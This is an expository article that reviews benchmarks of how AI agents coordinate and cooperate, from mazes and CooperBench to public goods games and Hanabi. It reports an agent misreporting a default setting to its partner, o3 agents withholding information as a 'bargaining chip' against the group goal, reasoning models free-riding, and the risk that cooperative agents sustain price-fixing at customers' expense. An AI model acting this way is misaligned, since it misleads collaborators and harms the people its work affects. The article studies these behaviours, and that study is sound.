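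Psychologists call this process of establishing a shared understanding "grounding". Davidson and colleagues had models rate a sample of dialogues, some of them between different models, for signs of grounding, such as sharing and merging the maps. Across 53 pairings, the grounding score correlates with progress at 0.69. Dialogues in which the agents planned more than three moves ahead averaged 0.75, against 0.47 for those in which they decided their moves as they went. Better models do more grounding and planning, but the link remains after adjusting for model strength. The researchers warn against interpreting it as causal.

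### Two programmers who cannot see each other's code

Khatua and colleagues' CooperBench tests AI agents on programming tasks, which are closer to paid work than a maze is. Each of its 652 tasks is to add two new features to an open-source software library. In the solo condition, one agent adds both. In the paired condition, two agents each add one feature in their own copy of the code. They can message each other at any time but can't see each other's copies. A program then merges the two sets of changes, and the result has to pass the tests for both features.

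The researchers wrote a joint solution for each set of features, so every task can be solved. The tasks are also designed to create conflicts, and in 77% of them even the reference solutions to the two features conflict when merged.

| Model | Tasks solved alone | Tasks solved as a pair | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 315 | 183 | 0.42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 307 | 168 | 0.45 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 236 | 91 | 0.61 |
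| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 141 | 87 | 0.38 |
| Qwen3-30B | 41 | 30 | 0.27 |

Khatua and colleagues report an average loss of 30% in their abstract, but the pooled counts imply 46%. When they weight easy and hard tasks evenly, the loss is 41%. The weakest model lost the smallest share, perhaps because its solo performance was already low. The loss is largest on tasks of medium difficulty. Extra computation for the solo agent does not seem to explain the loss, since each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair twice as many in total.

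The researchers read 50 failed runs to find out what went wrong. In 42% of them, an agent had clearly said what it was doing, but its partner acted as if it had not. In 32%, an agent failed to do what it had promised. The other 26% involved breakdowns in communication, such as unanswered questions.

In one failed pair, both agents were extending the same function in Jinja, a library for filling in web page templates. The first was adding an option to distinguish upper from lower case, which was meant to be off by default. The second was adding an option to reverse the order of the results. They exchanged ten messages, totaling over 3,000 words, mostly about who would edit which lines rather than what the code should do. To avoid a clash, the second agent put both options into its own version and reported that the case option was on by default. Neither agent noticed the discrepancy.

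This helps explain why messages reduced clashes without producing more working software. GPT-5 pairs solved 27.9% of tasks both with and without a message channel. Across the five models, the average was 17.1% with a channel and 17.6% without one.

The silent pairs also make the 46% harder to interpret. They lost as much as the talking pairs did, so bad messages can't be the main cause. Both kinds of pair had to hand in their work before anyone had seen or tested the combined code, whereas the solo agent could run it and fix what broke. Human programmers usually merge their changes and run the tests before they finish. A counterpart to the middle maze condition is missing. In it, one agent would get both feature descriptions but write each feature in a separate copy of the code, without seeing the merged result. If that agent also failed often, much of the loss would come from being unable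 to see and test the combined code.

### What happens in larger teams

Liu and colleagues tested teams of 2 to 100 agents on 30 computing tasks in three groups. In the easiest group, one agent needs to combine partial results, as in finding the largest number in a dataset. In the middle group, agents depend mainly on their neighbours, as in computing a running total. In the hardest group, which includes sorting, any agent may need data from any other. Each agent holds an equal share of the data and must submit the answer, and the team's score is the proportion of agents that get it right. For comparison, a solo agent gets all the data at once. The results below are for GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI. They show solo success, then team success, with the relative loss in brackets.

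| Agents | Combining results | Working with neighbours | Global reshuffling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 97% → 82% (0.15) | 90% → 62% (0.31) | 80% → 41% (0.49) |
| 10 | 77% → 51% (0.33) | 73% → 22% (0.70) | 60% → 9% (0.85) |
| 50 | 33% → 18% (0.46) | 30% → 6% (0.80) | 27% → 0% (1.00) |
| 100 | 20% → 10% (0.50) | 13% → 5% (0.62) | 10% → 0% (1.00) |

The team never matches the solo agent's success rate, even though larger teams should have an advantage. Each added agent brings its own share of data, all of which the solo agent must handle alone, and dividing up the data is most useful when there is too much for one agent. As the data grows, the solo agent's success on the easiest tasks falls from 97% to 20%, but it still does better than the team.

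The relative loss should be read alongside the raw scores. On the hardest tasks in the table, it doubles from 0.49 with 2 agents to 1.00 with 100, while the gap between solo and team scores shrinks from 39 percentage points to 10. The solo rates appear to be averages over 30 attempts, so the 10% rate at 100 agents would be three successes. Liu and colleagues ran each team set-up only once per task.

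The agents often organised themselves sensibly. When 20 agents running DeepSeek-V3.1 looked for the largest number, they sent almost all their messages to a single agent, which acted as collector although nobody had given it that role. The failures came later. In 37% of the runs the researchers classified, an agent submitted an answer before it had heard from enough of the others. In 30% the agents submitted conflicting answers, and in 29% an agent had all the data but miscalculated. Some runs failed in more than one way. One team of 100 agents had to compute a checksum, a single number derived from all the data. The agents submitted 12 different answers, and 86 of the agents gave the same one.

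Liu and colleagues conclude that agents are good at exchanging information but bad at combining it. Part of their evidence is that DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 88% on the easiest tasks with partial credit, but only 62% when answers had to be fully correct. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because on these tasks an agent that is missing some of the data can still earn partial credit by coming close to the right number.

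In a small CooperBench experiment on 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. The design implies that each new agent brings another feature that has to work, which would lower success even if coordination got no harder. If two features both work 68.6% of the time and fail independently, each works about 83% of the time. Three would then all work 57% of the time, and four 47%. The actual results are lower, which suggests that coordination gets harder as the team grows, though 46 tasks are too few to say by how much.

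### Scoring coordination inside one game

In their survival world, ALEM, Tessera and colleagues put tasks that one agent can do and tasks that need several into the same game and score them separately. Three copies of a model explore, gather materials, make tools and fight. At the start of each game, the program randomly chooses which rocks, buildings and enemies require more than one agent, how many they require, and whether the agents must act together or in turn. This prevents agents from relying on a memorised pattern. Each agent also has a speciality, and in the hardest setting it succeeds at another agent's speciality only 10% of the time.

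The base score and the coordination score are each a percentage of the rewards available for that kind of task. A model that has a higher base score than coordination score isn't necessarily worse at coordination, because the coordination rewards may be harder to earn. Comparing each score with its average across models is more informative.

| Model, hardest setting | Base score | Coordination score |
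|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.8% | 17.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.8% | 4.2% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 5.9% | 9.5% |
| Average of 13 models | 5.6% | 6.9% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro comes first on both base tasks and coordination. GPT-5.4 scores twice the average on base tasks but well below average on coordination, where it trails Gemma 4 26B, a much smaller open-weight model. The pattern is the same in the medium setting, but in the easiest one GPT-5.4's coordination score of 7.0% is slightly above the average of 6.6%. GPT-5.4's agents did interact with their teammates. They traded more than any other model's agents (about 49 trades per run, against 29 for Gemini's), but they revived fallen teammates only half as often as Gemini's did.

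GPT-5.4 is also the exception among the 13 models. The correlation between the two scores rises from 0.71 to 0.94 if we leave it out, and is still 0.85 if we leave out Gemini as well. The other models' scores are roughly what we would expect if one general ability produced both. The case for a separate ability therefore depends heavily on one model. The researchers ran GPT-5.4 ten times per setting, and its low score is probably not a fluke, but nobody has shown what causes it.

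Removing parts of the set-up gives better evidence that the two kinds of task make different demands. Without messages, Gemini's coordination score fell from 17.5% to 5.3%, while its base score fell only from 13.8% to 11.6%. Gemma 4 31B's coordination score fell from 8.8% to 3.8%, and its base score rose slightly. Cutting back the models' reasoning lowered both scores for both models. Coordination in this game thus seems to depend on useful communication as well as general reasoning. Messages help much more here than in CooperBench, where they help little, plausibly because ALEM's agents can see quickly whether a joint action worked and CooperBench's programmers can't.

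### What else could produce a gap

Davidson and colleagues see the gap as evidence that collaboration is a distinct kind of capability, and call their results an existence proof. But a pair in their experiment differs from a solo agent in more than having a partner.

A model working with a copy of itself also has a longer conversation than one working alone. The researchers found that the dialogues were not too long for the models to handle. Most ended within 20 to 40 messages, typically of under 100 tokens (about 75 words) each, and few failed by reaching the limit of 50 messages. This rules out a shortage of memory or time, but not an accumulation of small errors. If each message has a 99% chance of being free of serious mistakes, a 30-message conversation has only a $0.99^{30} \approx 74\%$ chance. A model could therefore succeed about a quarter less often even if it were no worse at dealing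 with a partner than at anything else.

The solo agent also proposes a whole route and can revise it, while the pair commits to one step at a time and fails if any step hits a wall. It would help to test two further conditions. In one, a single agent with both partial maps would move step by step, using as many messages as the pair. In the other, two copies would each see the full maze, so they would have to agree on moves but have no facts to exchange.

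Unfamiliar interfaces are another possible cause. Developers train chat models to talk to users, and most interfaces offer no way to mark a message as coming from a fellow agent. Davidson and colleagues worried that models would be too agreeable towards a partner they mistook for a user, so they labelled each message and explained the arrangement at the start. They did not measure how much this helped. In ALEM, Gemma 4 31B scored 0.7% on coordination when given only the rules of the original game, and 8.8% when also given the coordination rules and on-screen cues. However, Khatua and colleagues repeatedly revised their prompt in response to failures and report only marginal gains, so better wording alone may not close the gap on programming tasks.

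*CoCoBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of household tasks for simulated robots, adds a control that the other studies lack. It keeps the tasks, robots and available actions the same and varies whether a model plans for all the robots together or makes a separate plan for each. Central planning worked better, and simple messages between the separate planners closed only part of the gap. But a central planner also has every robot's observations, so this design again mixes the loss from split information with the loss from collaborating.

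| Study | Solo comparison | Does the solo agent face split information? | Check on communication | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues | One agent with both partial maps | Yes | Length of dialogue | GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 |
| Khatua and colleagues | One agent writes both features | No | Pairs without messages | GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Liu and colleagues | One agent with all the data | No | Share of memory used | DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS-120B |
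| Tessera and colleagues | Base tasks within the same team game | Does not apply | Teams without messages | GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Chen and colleagues | One planner for all robots | No | Separate planners with messages | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 |

The models in the first three rows date from 2025, and developers have since released stronger ones than any in the table. Among the newer models in Chen and colleagues' tests, those with high overall scores could still perform unevenly across four kinds of coordination: dividing up jobs, doing steps in the right order, sharing a tool and handing over objects. Scores for the four kinds were almost unrelated across GPT-5.6 Sol's runs, with correlations between −0.10 and 0.16, which shows that they measure different things in that model's behaviour. These correlations don't show whether models that are good at one kind also tend to be good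 at the others, because that requires comparing different models.

The best evidence in the maze study that coordination is a separate ability is the contrast between o3 and GPT-5. Both did very well alone on grids of up to 12 by 12, but when the researchers enlarged the mazes for pairs to 8 by 8 and 10 by 10, GPT-5 lost almost nothing and o3 lost a lot. However, GPT-5 may just be better at solving mazes, since two models can differ in skill even when both score near 100% alone.

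GPT-5's results vary even more from task to task. Its relative loss is about 0.03 in the six-by-six mazes and 0.42 in CooperBench. The loss therefore depends on the task as well as the model, so one benchmark can't measure it. In the maze, two agents can exchange everything they know in a few messages and then check each move against it. The agents in CooperBench have to anticipate how code they can't see will behave when someone else merges it with theirs.

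## Willingness to help and ability to carry it out

The agents in the mazes and in CooperBench had every reason to help each other, and most of their failures look like mistakes. A group can also fail because members who could help don't. A colleague who never sends you a file may be unwilling, or may have missed your email.

Yadav and colleagues designed their experiment to separate willingness to help from the ability to carry it out. The ten agents in their game play employees of an invented company. Each starts with its own share of 100 pieces of information, such as a department's budget, and each task requires four pieces chosen at random. A public directory lists who holds each piece. An agent loses nothing by sharing, since it keeps a copy, and the prompt asks the agents to cooperate and to maximise the group's revenue. The ceiling is again the 204 tasks completed by the scripted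 team, which asks, answers and submits without delay.

### Automating half of the exchange

Every exchange needs one agent to ask and another to share. Yadav and colleagues reran the game with a program doing one of these jobs. In one version, the program requested every missing piece from every agent that held it, so the models only had to send pieces and submit finished tasks. In the other, it answered every request truthfully, so the models only had to ask for pieces and submit finished tasks.

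The table shows the percentage of the 204-task ceiling that each team reached. The last column multiplies the two automated scores together.

| Model | Nothing automated | Asking automated | Sharing automated | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 73 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 53 |
| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 18 |
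| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 22 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 14 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 4 |

The o3 agents could do the work. With sharing automated, they reached 95% of the ceiling and submitted every task that was ready. When they had to share for themselves and only asking was automated, they reached just 15%. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% in the same condition, and the little it lost came mostly from asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern to o3, sharing well but asking badly.

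Moderate withholding can leave most tasks incomplete, because each task needs all four pieces. When requests were automated, the o3 agents answered 62% of them. If each piece had a 62% chance of arriving and nobody asked twice, all four would arrive $0.62^4 \approx 15\%$ of the time.

If asking and sharing were independent steps, a team's score with nothing automated should be close to the product of its score with asking automated and its score with sharing automated. For six of the eight models, it is within about 10 points. The exceptions are o3-mini and GPT-5-mini, which scored far higher than the product predicts. Automating the asking made both of them worse, which is odd if their only problem was unwillingness to share. The program sent repeated requests to every holder, which may have overwhelmed them. The share of ready tasks that o3-mini submitted fell from 95% to 61%, although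 submitting doesn't depend on willingness to share. The test is therefore good evidence of withholding by o3, but much weaker evidence of withholding by o3-mini.

### Unwilling or misinformed?

The agents also had to write private thoughts each round. Yadav and colleagues searched 8,807 of these for phrases about withholding, bargaining or putting one's own tasks first. They found such phrases in 39% of o3's thoughts, 8% of GPT-5-mini's, 0.1% of o3-mini's and none of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One o3 agent called a piece of information "a great bargaining chip". The search counted every use of the word "leverage", including harmless ones, so the 39% may be somewhat too high.

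So o3 seems to have withheld information on purpose, but it may have misunderstood the game. The printed prompt instructs agents to "transfer" information without mentioning that the sender keeps a copy. It also displays every agent's revenue, which could make the game look competitive. One o3 agent planned to wait for replies before sending anything "so I can retain what I need", which makes sense only if sending a piece means losing it. But Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 shared freely after reading the same prompt, and any agent could have noticed that the pieces it sent stayed on its own list. Adding a sentence to the prompt saying that senders keep a copy would be an easy way to test whether o3 misunderstood.

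Yadav and colleagues tried three remedies: spelling out the steps of perfect play, paying the sender a bonus worth 10% of a task for each piece shared, and hiding public notices, the other agents' revenues, and the agent's own earlier thoughts. Scores are again percentages of the ceiling.

| Model | No remedy | Explicit steps | Bonus for sharing | Less information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 17 | 31 | 49 | 21 |
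| GPT-5-mini | 39 | 77 | 67 | 57 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46 | 82 | 67 | 58 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 69 | 62 | 55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 81 | 80 | 79 |

The researchers conclude that explicit steps help models that lack skill, and that bonuses help models that lack willingness. This fits o3, whose output nearly tripled with the bonus, but not GPT-5-mini, which did well when sharing was automated and yet gained more from the explicit steps than from the bonus. One of those steps is to send information to anyone who requests it. If this instruction doubles a team's output, the models probably withheld much of the information earlier because they misread what the goal required.

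The bonus also doesn't show whether o3 shared too little because it was selfish or because it was confused. A selfish agent would share more when paid to, but so would a confused one, because the payment makes it obvious that the designers want agents to share. Hiding the league table barely helped, so rivalry doesn't seem to be the main cause.

### Five agents and a lake

Agents lose nothing by sharing in this game, but helping often means giving something up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, an early test of whether language models can manage a shared resource. In one version, five copies of a language model catch fish from a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents choose their catches privately and then talk. If less than 5 tons are left, the fishery collapses. Otherwise, the remaining fish double, up to the lake's limit.

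Five agents can each take 10 tons of fish every month indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons instead, 40 tons remain after the first catch and grow to 80. After a second catch of 60 tons, 20 remain and grow to 40, and the third catch empties the lake. The agents catch 160 tons in total, compared with 600 tons in a year if each had taken 10 tons a month.

Most of the 15 models failed to sustain the resource, though stronger models did better. Groups of GPT-4o agents kept it going for the full 12 months in 8 of 15 runs, and groups of Claude 3 Opus agents did so in 7. Groups of small models usually exhausted it in the first month. How often a model chose a sustainable catch in a solo test explained 92% of the variation in how long its groups lasted.

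Solo ability probably predicts so well because much of the difficulty in GovSim is planning ahead. Even an agent that cares only about its own catch over the year has reason to hold back. Piatti and colleagues found that groups survived four months longer on average when each agent's memory included a warning that the stock would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. They call this "universalization", the moral principle of asking what would happen if everybody acted the same way. But the warning also tells the agents how much they can safely take, so it may have made them more competent rather than more considerate. Communication also helped, as agents that could not talk overused the resource by 22% more than agents that could.

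### Paying into a common pot

A public goods game requires less foresight but gives players more reason to act selfishly. Each player decides how much to contribute to a pot, and the organiser multiplies the total and divides it equally among the players. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven copies of a model played 15 rounds, with 20 tokens each per round and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven share one pot, an agent gets back $1.6/7 \approx 0.23$ tokens for each token it contributes, and the other six get about 1.37 between them.

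In each round, the agents could also join a group whose members could reward or punish one another. A reward cost the giver 1 token and gave the recipient 1. A punishment cost the giver 1 token and the recipient 3. Each agent received another 20 tokens per round for rewards and punishments, so it ended a round with 52 tokens if everyone contributed everything and 40 if nobody contributed. The table shows some of the results. In the human experiment behind this design, people contributed 18.3 tokens on average.

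| Model | Average contribution | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 46.8 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 48.1 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, low reasoning | 9.3 | 43.7 |
| o3-mini, medium reasoning | 11.1 | 41.5 |
| o3-mini, high reasoning (one run) | 12.6 | 37.0 |

The reasoning models contributed less on average, as Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues emphasise, but o3-mini's contributions rose with the amount of reasoning while its payoffs fell. In the o3-mini team that contributed most, agents gave an average of 12.6 tokens. Their average payoff should have been $40 + 0.6 \times 12.6 \approx 47.6$, but they received only 37.0, less than the 40 they would have had if nobody had contributed. Rewards only move tokens between agents, so punishment must have destroyed the missing 10.6 tokens per agent.

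Li and Shirado (2025), in *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, used a simpler game. Four players each keep or contribute 100 points. The organiser doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, so each 100 points contributed returns 50 to the contributor. They ran 100 single-round trials with each model.

| Developer | Contributed without reasoning | Contributed with reasoning |
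|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (GPT-4o, o1) | 96 | 20 |
| Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking) | 100 | 2 |
| DeepSeek (V3, R1) | 23 | 0 |
| Anthropic (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking off and on) | 99 | 93 |

The cleanest test of whether reasoning makes models selfish is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the researchers switched reasoning on and off in the same model. The difference there is small. The larger gap between GPT-4o and o1 in the first two rows is weaker evidence, because those models differ in more than their reasoning.

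In a separate test, Li and Shirado had GPT-4o reason in steps before deciding, and its contribution rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote these steps itself, and in one example the last step was to consider uncertainty and "ensure self-interest". Self-interest was not in the prompt, so GPT-4o may have added a goal while reasoning, as well as working out how to reach it.

Over ten rounds, groups of four GPT-4o agents earned about five times as much as groups of four o1 agents. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, and the GPT-4o agents gradually contributed less. Choosing a model by its individual earnings in mixed groups would therefore favor o1, the model that lowers group earnings.

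### When cooperation pays

In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told each model to maximise its own points, whereas the models in the experiments with pots were not told what to aim for. They tested six models in four social dilemmas, including the prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game with the same structure as the helping game described earlier. In their version, each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect (refuse to help). If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

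In one-shot games, the five newer models nearly always defected, with or without reasoning. The average payoff was 7 on a scale from 0 (everyone defects) to 100 (everyone cooperates). Only the older GPT-4o often cooperated, and the others exploited it.

The researchers then changed the games so that cooperation could serve a selfish player. The simplest change is to repeat the game with the same partner. Suppose there is an 80% chance of another round after each one, and each player cooperates until the other defects, then defects for ever. Continued cooperation is worth

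$$\frac{2}{1-0.8} = 10$$

points on average. Defecting at once earns 3 points in the first round and 1 in each later round, which comes to

$$3 + \frac{0.8 \times 1}{1-0.8} = 7.$$

With these payoffs, cooperation is worthwhile whenever the chance of another round is at least 50%.

Repetition raised the average payoff to 59. Mediation raised it to 70. Players could delegate their decision to a mediator, which played on their behalf under rules everyone could see. Contracts, in which players agreed on payments that depended on what each player did, raised it to 80. Reputation helped much less. When partners changed every round and agents saw each new partner's record, the average was 32, and it fell to 23 when they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners. In theory, all these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation.

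The models that defected in the one-shot games were mostly the ones that did best here. With a mediator, Gemini 3 Flash scored 87 with reasoning and GPT-4o scored 24. Tewolde and colleagues also simulated a population in which users keep switching to the models that earn the most. The average payoff rose to 99 or more with repetition, mediation or contracts, but fell to 2 without any of the three.

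### Cooperation and coordination in the same test

*CoopEval* mostly measures cooperation. In *GT-HarmBench*, Cobben, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured both cooperation and coordination in the same 15 models. They used GPT-5.1 to turn a catalogue of AI risks into 1,535 short stories, each with the structure of a two-player game. In one, a defence minister must decide whether to limit autonomous weapons while a rival state makes the same choice. Two copies of the same model play against each other without exchanging messages, and the score is how often their choices maximise the players' total payoff.

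| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Stag hunt | Coordination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98% | 70% | 91% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84% | 84% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 72% | 66% |
| GPT-5.2 | 59% | 31% | 81% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9% | 31% | 92% |
| Qwen3 30B | 13% | 38% | 50% |

In the stag hunt, both players do best if they both take a risk, but a player who takes it alone does badly. In the coordination game, they only have to make the same choice, such as both picking heads or both picking tails.

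Gemini 3 Pro almost never cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma but tied for first in coordination. GPT-4o usually cooperated but was among the worst at coordination. Across all 15 models, the correlation between prisoner's dilemma and coordination scores is about 0.04. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5, but the differences between individual models are large. Some of the coordination scores may be too high because the models often chose the first option on the list. In a version that also stated the payoffs, shuffling the options lowered the average score by 10.5 percentage points.

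Cobben and colleagues found no clear link between general capability and these scores, but presentation mattered a great deal. When they removed the stories from the prisoner's dilemmas and left only the payoffs, the models made the selfish choice about 91% of the time on average. Without the story, a model may treat the dilemma as a game theory exam question rather than a question about what a decent minister should do.

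The researchers also tested remedies. An imagined mediator who privately advises both players raised the average score across all the games from 62% to 93%. But some remedies backfired in Chicken, a game in which each player can swerve or drive straight on, and they crash if neither swerves. A player who expects the other to swerve can take advantage by driving straight on, and models often did so when the prompt described a contract under which the other player would swerve. Crashes rose from 6% of games to 38% with the contract, and to 26% with messages between the players.

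### Is defection a mistake?

Whether defecting in a one-shot dilemma is a mistake depends on the player's goal. When Tewolde and colleagues tell a model to maximise its own points, it is right to defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does. GPT-4o sometimes got this wrong by working out which action was best and then choosing at random to "stay unpredictable". A metric that counts cooperative moves would give it a higher score for this mistake.

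An agent told to maximise the group's revenue is failing if it withholds information, as the o3 agents did, even if the cause is a misreading. The experiments by Li and Shirado and by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are harder to judge because the prompts gave no goal. A model that keeps its points in these experiments has assumed that its own payoff is what counts, and a model that contributes has assumed something else. They differ in their values, or in their guesses about what the experimenter wants, and neither has solved the problem incorrectly.

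Mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma is not a failure of coordination, because better predictions would not change what either player does. In the stag hunt, by contrast, both players want the same outcome and neither would gain by abandoning it. If both play safe, they miss an outcome they would have reached had each expected the other to cooperate.

This also helps explain why stronger models did better in GovSim and with most of Tewolde and colleagues' mechanisms, where cooperation is a good strategy even for a selfish player, but often did worse in one-shot games, where it isn't. We would expect both results from models that are better at pursuing whatever goal they adopt. But Claude Opus 4.5 cooperated in 98% of Cobben and colleagues' prisoner's dilemmas, so not all capable models adopt a selfish goal.

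Playing against a copy complicates the argument for defection. Suppose a player in the prisoner's dilemma above believes that its partner will make the same choice with probability $p$. It then expects $2p$ points from cooperating and $p + 3(1-p) = 3 - 2p$ from defecting, so cooperation looks better when $p$ is above 3/4. Decision theorists disagree about whether this is a good reason to cooperate, since neither player's choice causes the other's. The question is a practical one for teams of identical models.

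### Cooperation at someone else's expense

Sometimes we want to prevent cooperation. For example, two shops buy lamps for \$4 each and can sell them for \$6 or \$10. At \$6, 100 people buy a lamp, and at \$10 only 60 do. If both shops charge \$6, they split the sales and earn \$100 each. If both charge \$10, they earn \$180 each. If only one charges \$6, it gets all the customers and earns \$200, while the other earns nothing.

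For the shops, this is a prisoner's dilemma, and fixing the price at \$10 is the cooperative solution. If the shops are scored by their total profit, price-fixers get 100% of the maximum and honest competitors get 56%. But price-fixing gains the shops \$160, while the 60 people who still buy lamps pay \$240 more in total and the other 40 go without.

Tewolde and colleagues warn that their mechanisms could support collusion of this kind. Repetition certainly could, because if the shops meet repeatedly and any undercutting ends the agreement for good, price-fixing is worthwhile as long as there is at least a 20% chance of another round. An agent that scores well at sustaining cooperation in the laboratory may therefore also be good at sustaining a price-fixing agreement.

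A metric that rewards cooperation itself would count the cartel as a success and rank the o3-mini agents whose punishments were ruinous above those that contributed more modestly. It is safer to give the agents a goal and score the outcome against it for everyone affected, which here includes the customers as well as the shops. Separate tests of asking and sharing, like those of Yadav and colleagues, can then show whether agents score low because they can't help or because they don't.

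## Working with unfamiliar or different partners

The agents in the mazes, CooperBench and the revenue game mostly worked with copies of themselves. Outside the laboratory, an agent may have to work with another company's agent or with an unfamiliar person.

In self-play, an agent trains or is tested with copies of itself. In cross-play, it works with partners it did not train or develop with. Zero-shot coordination is the problem of preparing an agent for such partners without joint practice. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, imagine designers who build agents separately and are allowed to agree on a general training method, but not on a strategy for the game. In ad hoc teamwork, an agent joins an existing team whose members may never have prepared for a stranger, and it usually learns how they play while working with them.

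### What a self-play score hides

Suppose agents A and B each score 10 with a copy of themselves and 2 with each other.

| | Partner A | Partner B |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent A** | 10 | 2 |
| **Agent B** | 2 | 10 |

Suppose agents A and B each score 10 in self-play, where an agent is paired with a copy of itself, but 2 with each other. If the partner is equally likely to be A or B, each averages 6. Now add agent C, which scores 7 with every partner, including a copy of itself. C has the lowest self-play score, but when all three partners are equally likely, it averages 7, while A and B average $(10 + 2 + 7)/3 \approx 6.3$.

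Hu and colleagues use a small game to show how training can produce agents like A and B. Two strangers each pull one of ten levers and score only if they pull the same one. Nine levers are worth 1 point and the other is worth 0.9. An agent trained by self-play settles on one of the 1-point levers, because no other choice scores higher when its partner is a copy of itself. Two agents trained separately then match with probability 1/9 and score about 0.11 on average. The 0.9 lever is a much better choice with a stranger because it is unique, like the single house on Schelling's map.

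Their training method, Other-Play, randomly relabels the options that the game treats as interchangeable. The agent maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\left[J(\pi_1, \phi(\pi_2))\right],$$

where $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$ are the two players' strategies, $J$ is their expected score and $\phi$ is a random relabelling. An agent that can't count on its partner to mean the same thing by "lever 3" learns to pull the 0.9 lever.

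### Overcooked and Hanabi

For *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019), Carroll, Shah and colleagues built a simple version of Overcooked, a video game about cooks who share a cramped kitchen. In their version, two players make onion soup. They trained programs to imitate human players and used some of these as stand-ins for human partners. Agents trained in self-play, where they practice with copies of themselves, did very well together but much worse with the stand-ins. In a ring-shaped kitchen, the self-play agents played as if traffic flowed in only one direction, and they kept colliding with people until the person gave way.

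Carroll and colleagues then tested 60 people, each with one type of agent. An agent that had trained with an imitator scored significantly higher than the self-play agents. The advantage was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people adapted to their partners. Self-play had worked well in chess-like games, where an opponent's unexpected move is often a mistake that helps you, but in a shared kitchen a partner's unexpected move can lower the team's score.

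In *The Hanabi Challenge*, Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) proposed the card game Hanabi as a harder test. Players see everyone's cards except their own and try to build five coloured stacks in order from 1 to 5, for at most 25 points. A hint can only point out all of a player's cards of one colour or rank, and hints are scarce, so good players use conventions to give them extra meaning.

Hu and colleagues trained twelve agents with the same method, varying only the random seed and the network design. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with and 2.52 with one another. In one case, a hint about the fifth colour meant "discard your first card" to the agent that gave it and "play your second card" to its partner. Other-Play raised the agents' average score with one another to 15.32, or 22.07 when they also learned to predict which cards were playable. Twenty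 members of a board game club then played one game with each of two bots, averaging 15.75 with the Other-Play bot and 9.15 with the self-play bot.

After these results, many researchers expected that working with unfamiliar partners would require human data or new training algorithms. Later benchmarks, including a harder version of Overcooked and the cooperative card game Yokai, seemed to confirm this.

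### What language models changed

Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, got good results on both benchmarks without a new training algorithm. They gave a language model two hours to write a program that plays the game, test it with copies of itself and revise it. They told the model that its program would play with partners written independently. Each cell below gives the self-play score, then the score between independent runs of the same method.

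| Game | Ordinary self-play training | Best published baseline in cross-play | Claude Fable 5.1's programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked V2, simple kitchen | 172, 36 | 170, 112 | 200, 196 |
| Overcooked V2, kitchen that requires a new convention during play | 194, −30 | 95, 23 | 231, 218 |
| Yokai, nine cards | 7.5, 1.6 | 6.6, 4.8 | 7.0, 7.0 |
| Hanabi | 24.5, 15.6 | 24.5, 24.4 | 20.6, 19.5 |

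The programs lose little or no performance with an unfamiliar partner, though they still play Hanabi less well than the best trained agents. Programs written by different models also worked together. In Overcooked V2 and Yokai, they scored higher than the best baseline did when agents from separate runs of its method played together, and GPT-6 Astra's programs did best with Claude Fable 5.1's.

Part of the explanation may be that the language models had all learned from similar text, so even independent runs shared some background, while the older agents had learned from scratch. People also rely on shared background when they meet strangers. Memory of the benchmark itself is unlikely to explain the results, because GPT-6 Astra could not name any of the six standard kitchens, and the models also did well in two kitchens that the researchers had just designed.

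Language models that choose each move directly can also avoid the collapse that Hu and colleagues saw. In *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026), teams of Grok 3 Mini copies averaged 14.9 points at Hanabi, teams of o4-mini copies averaged 11.3, and mixed teams scored in between.

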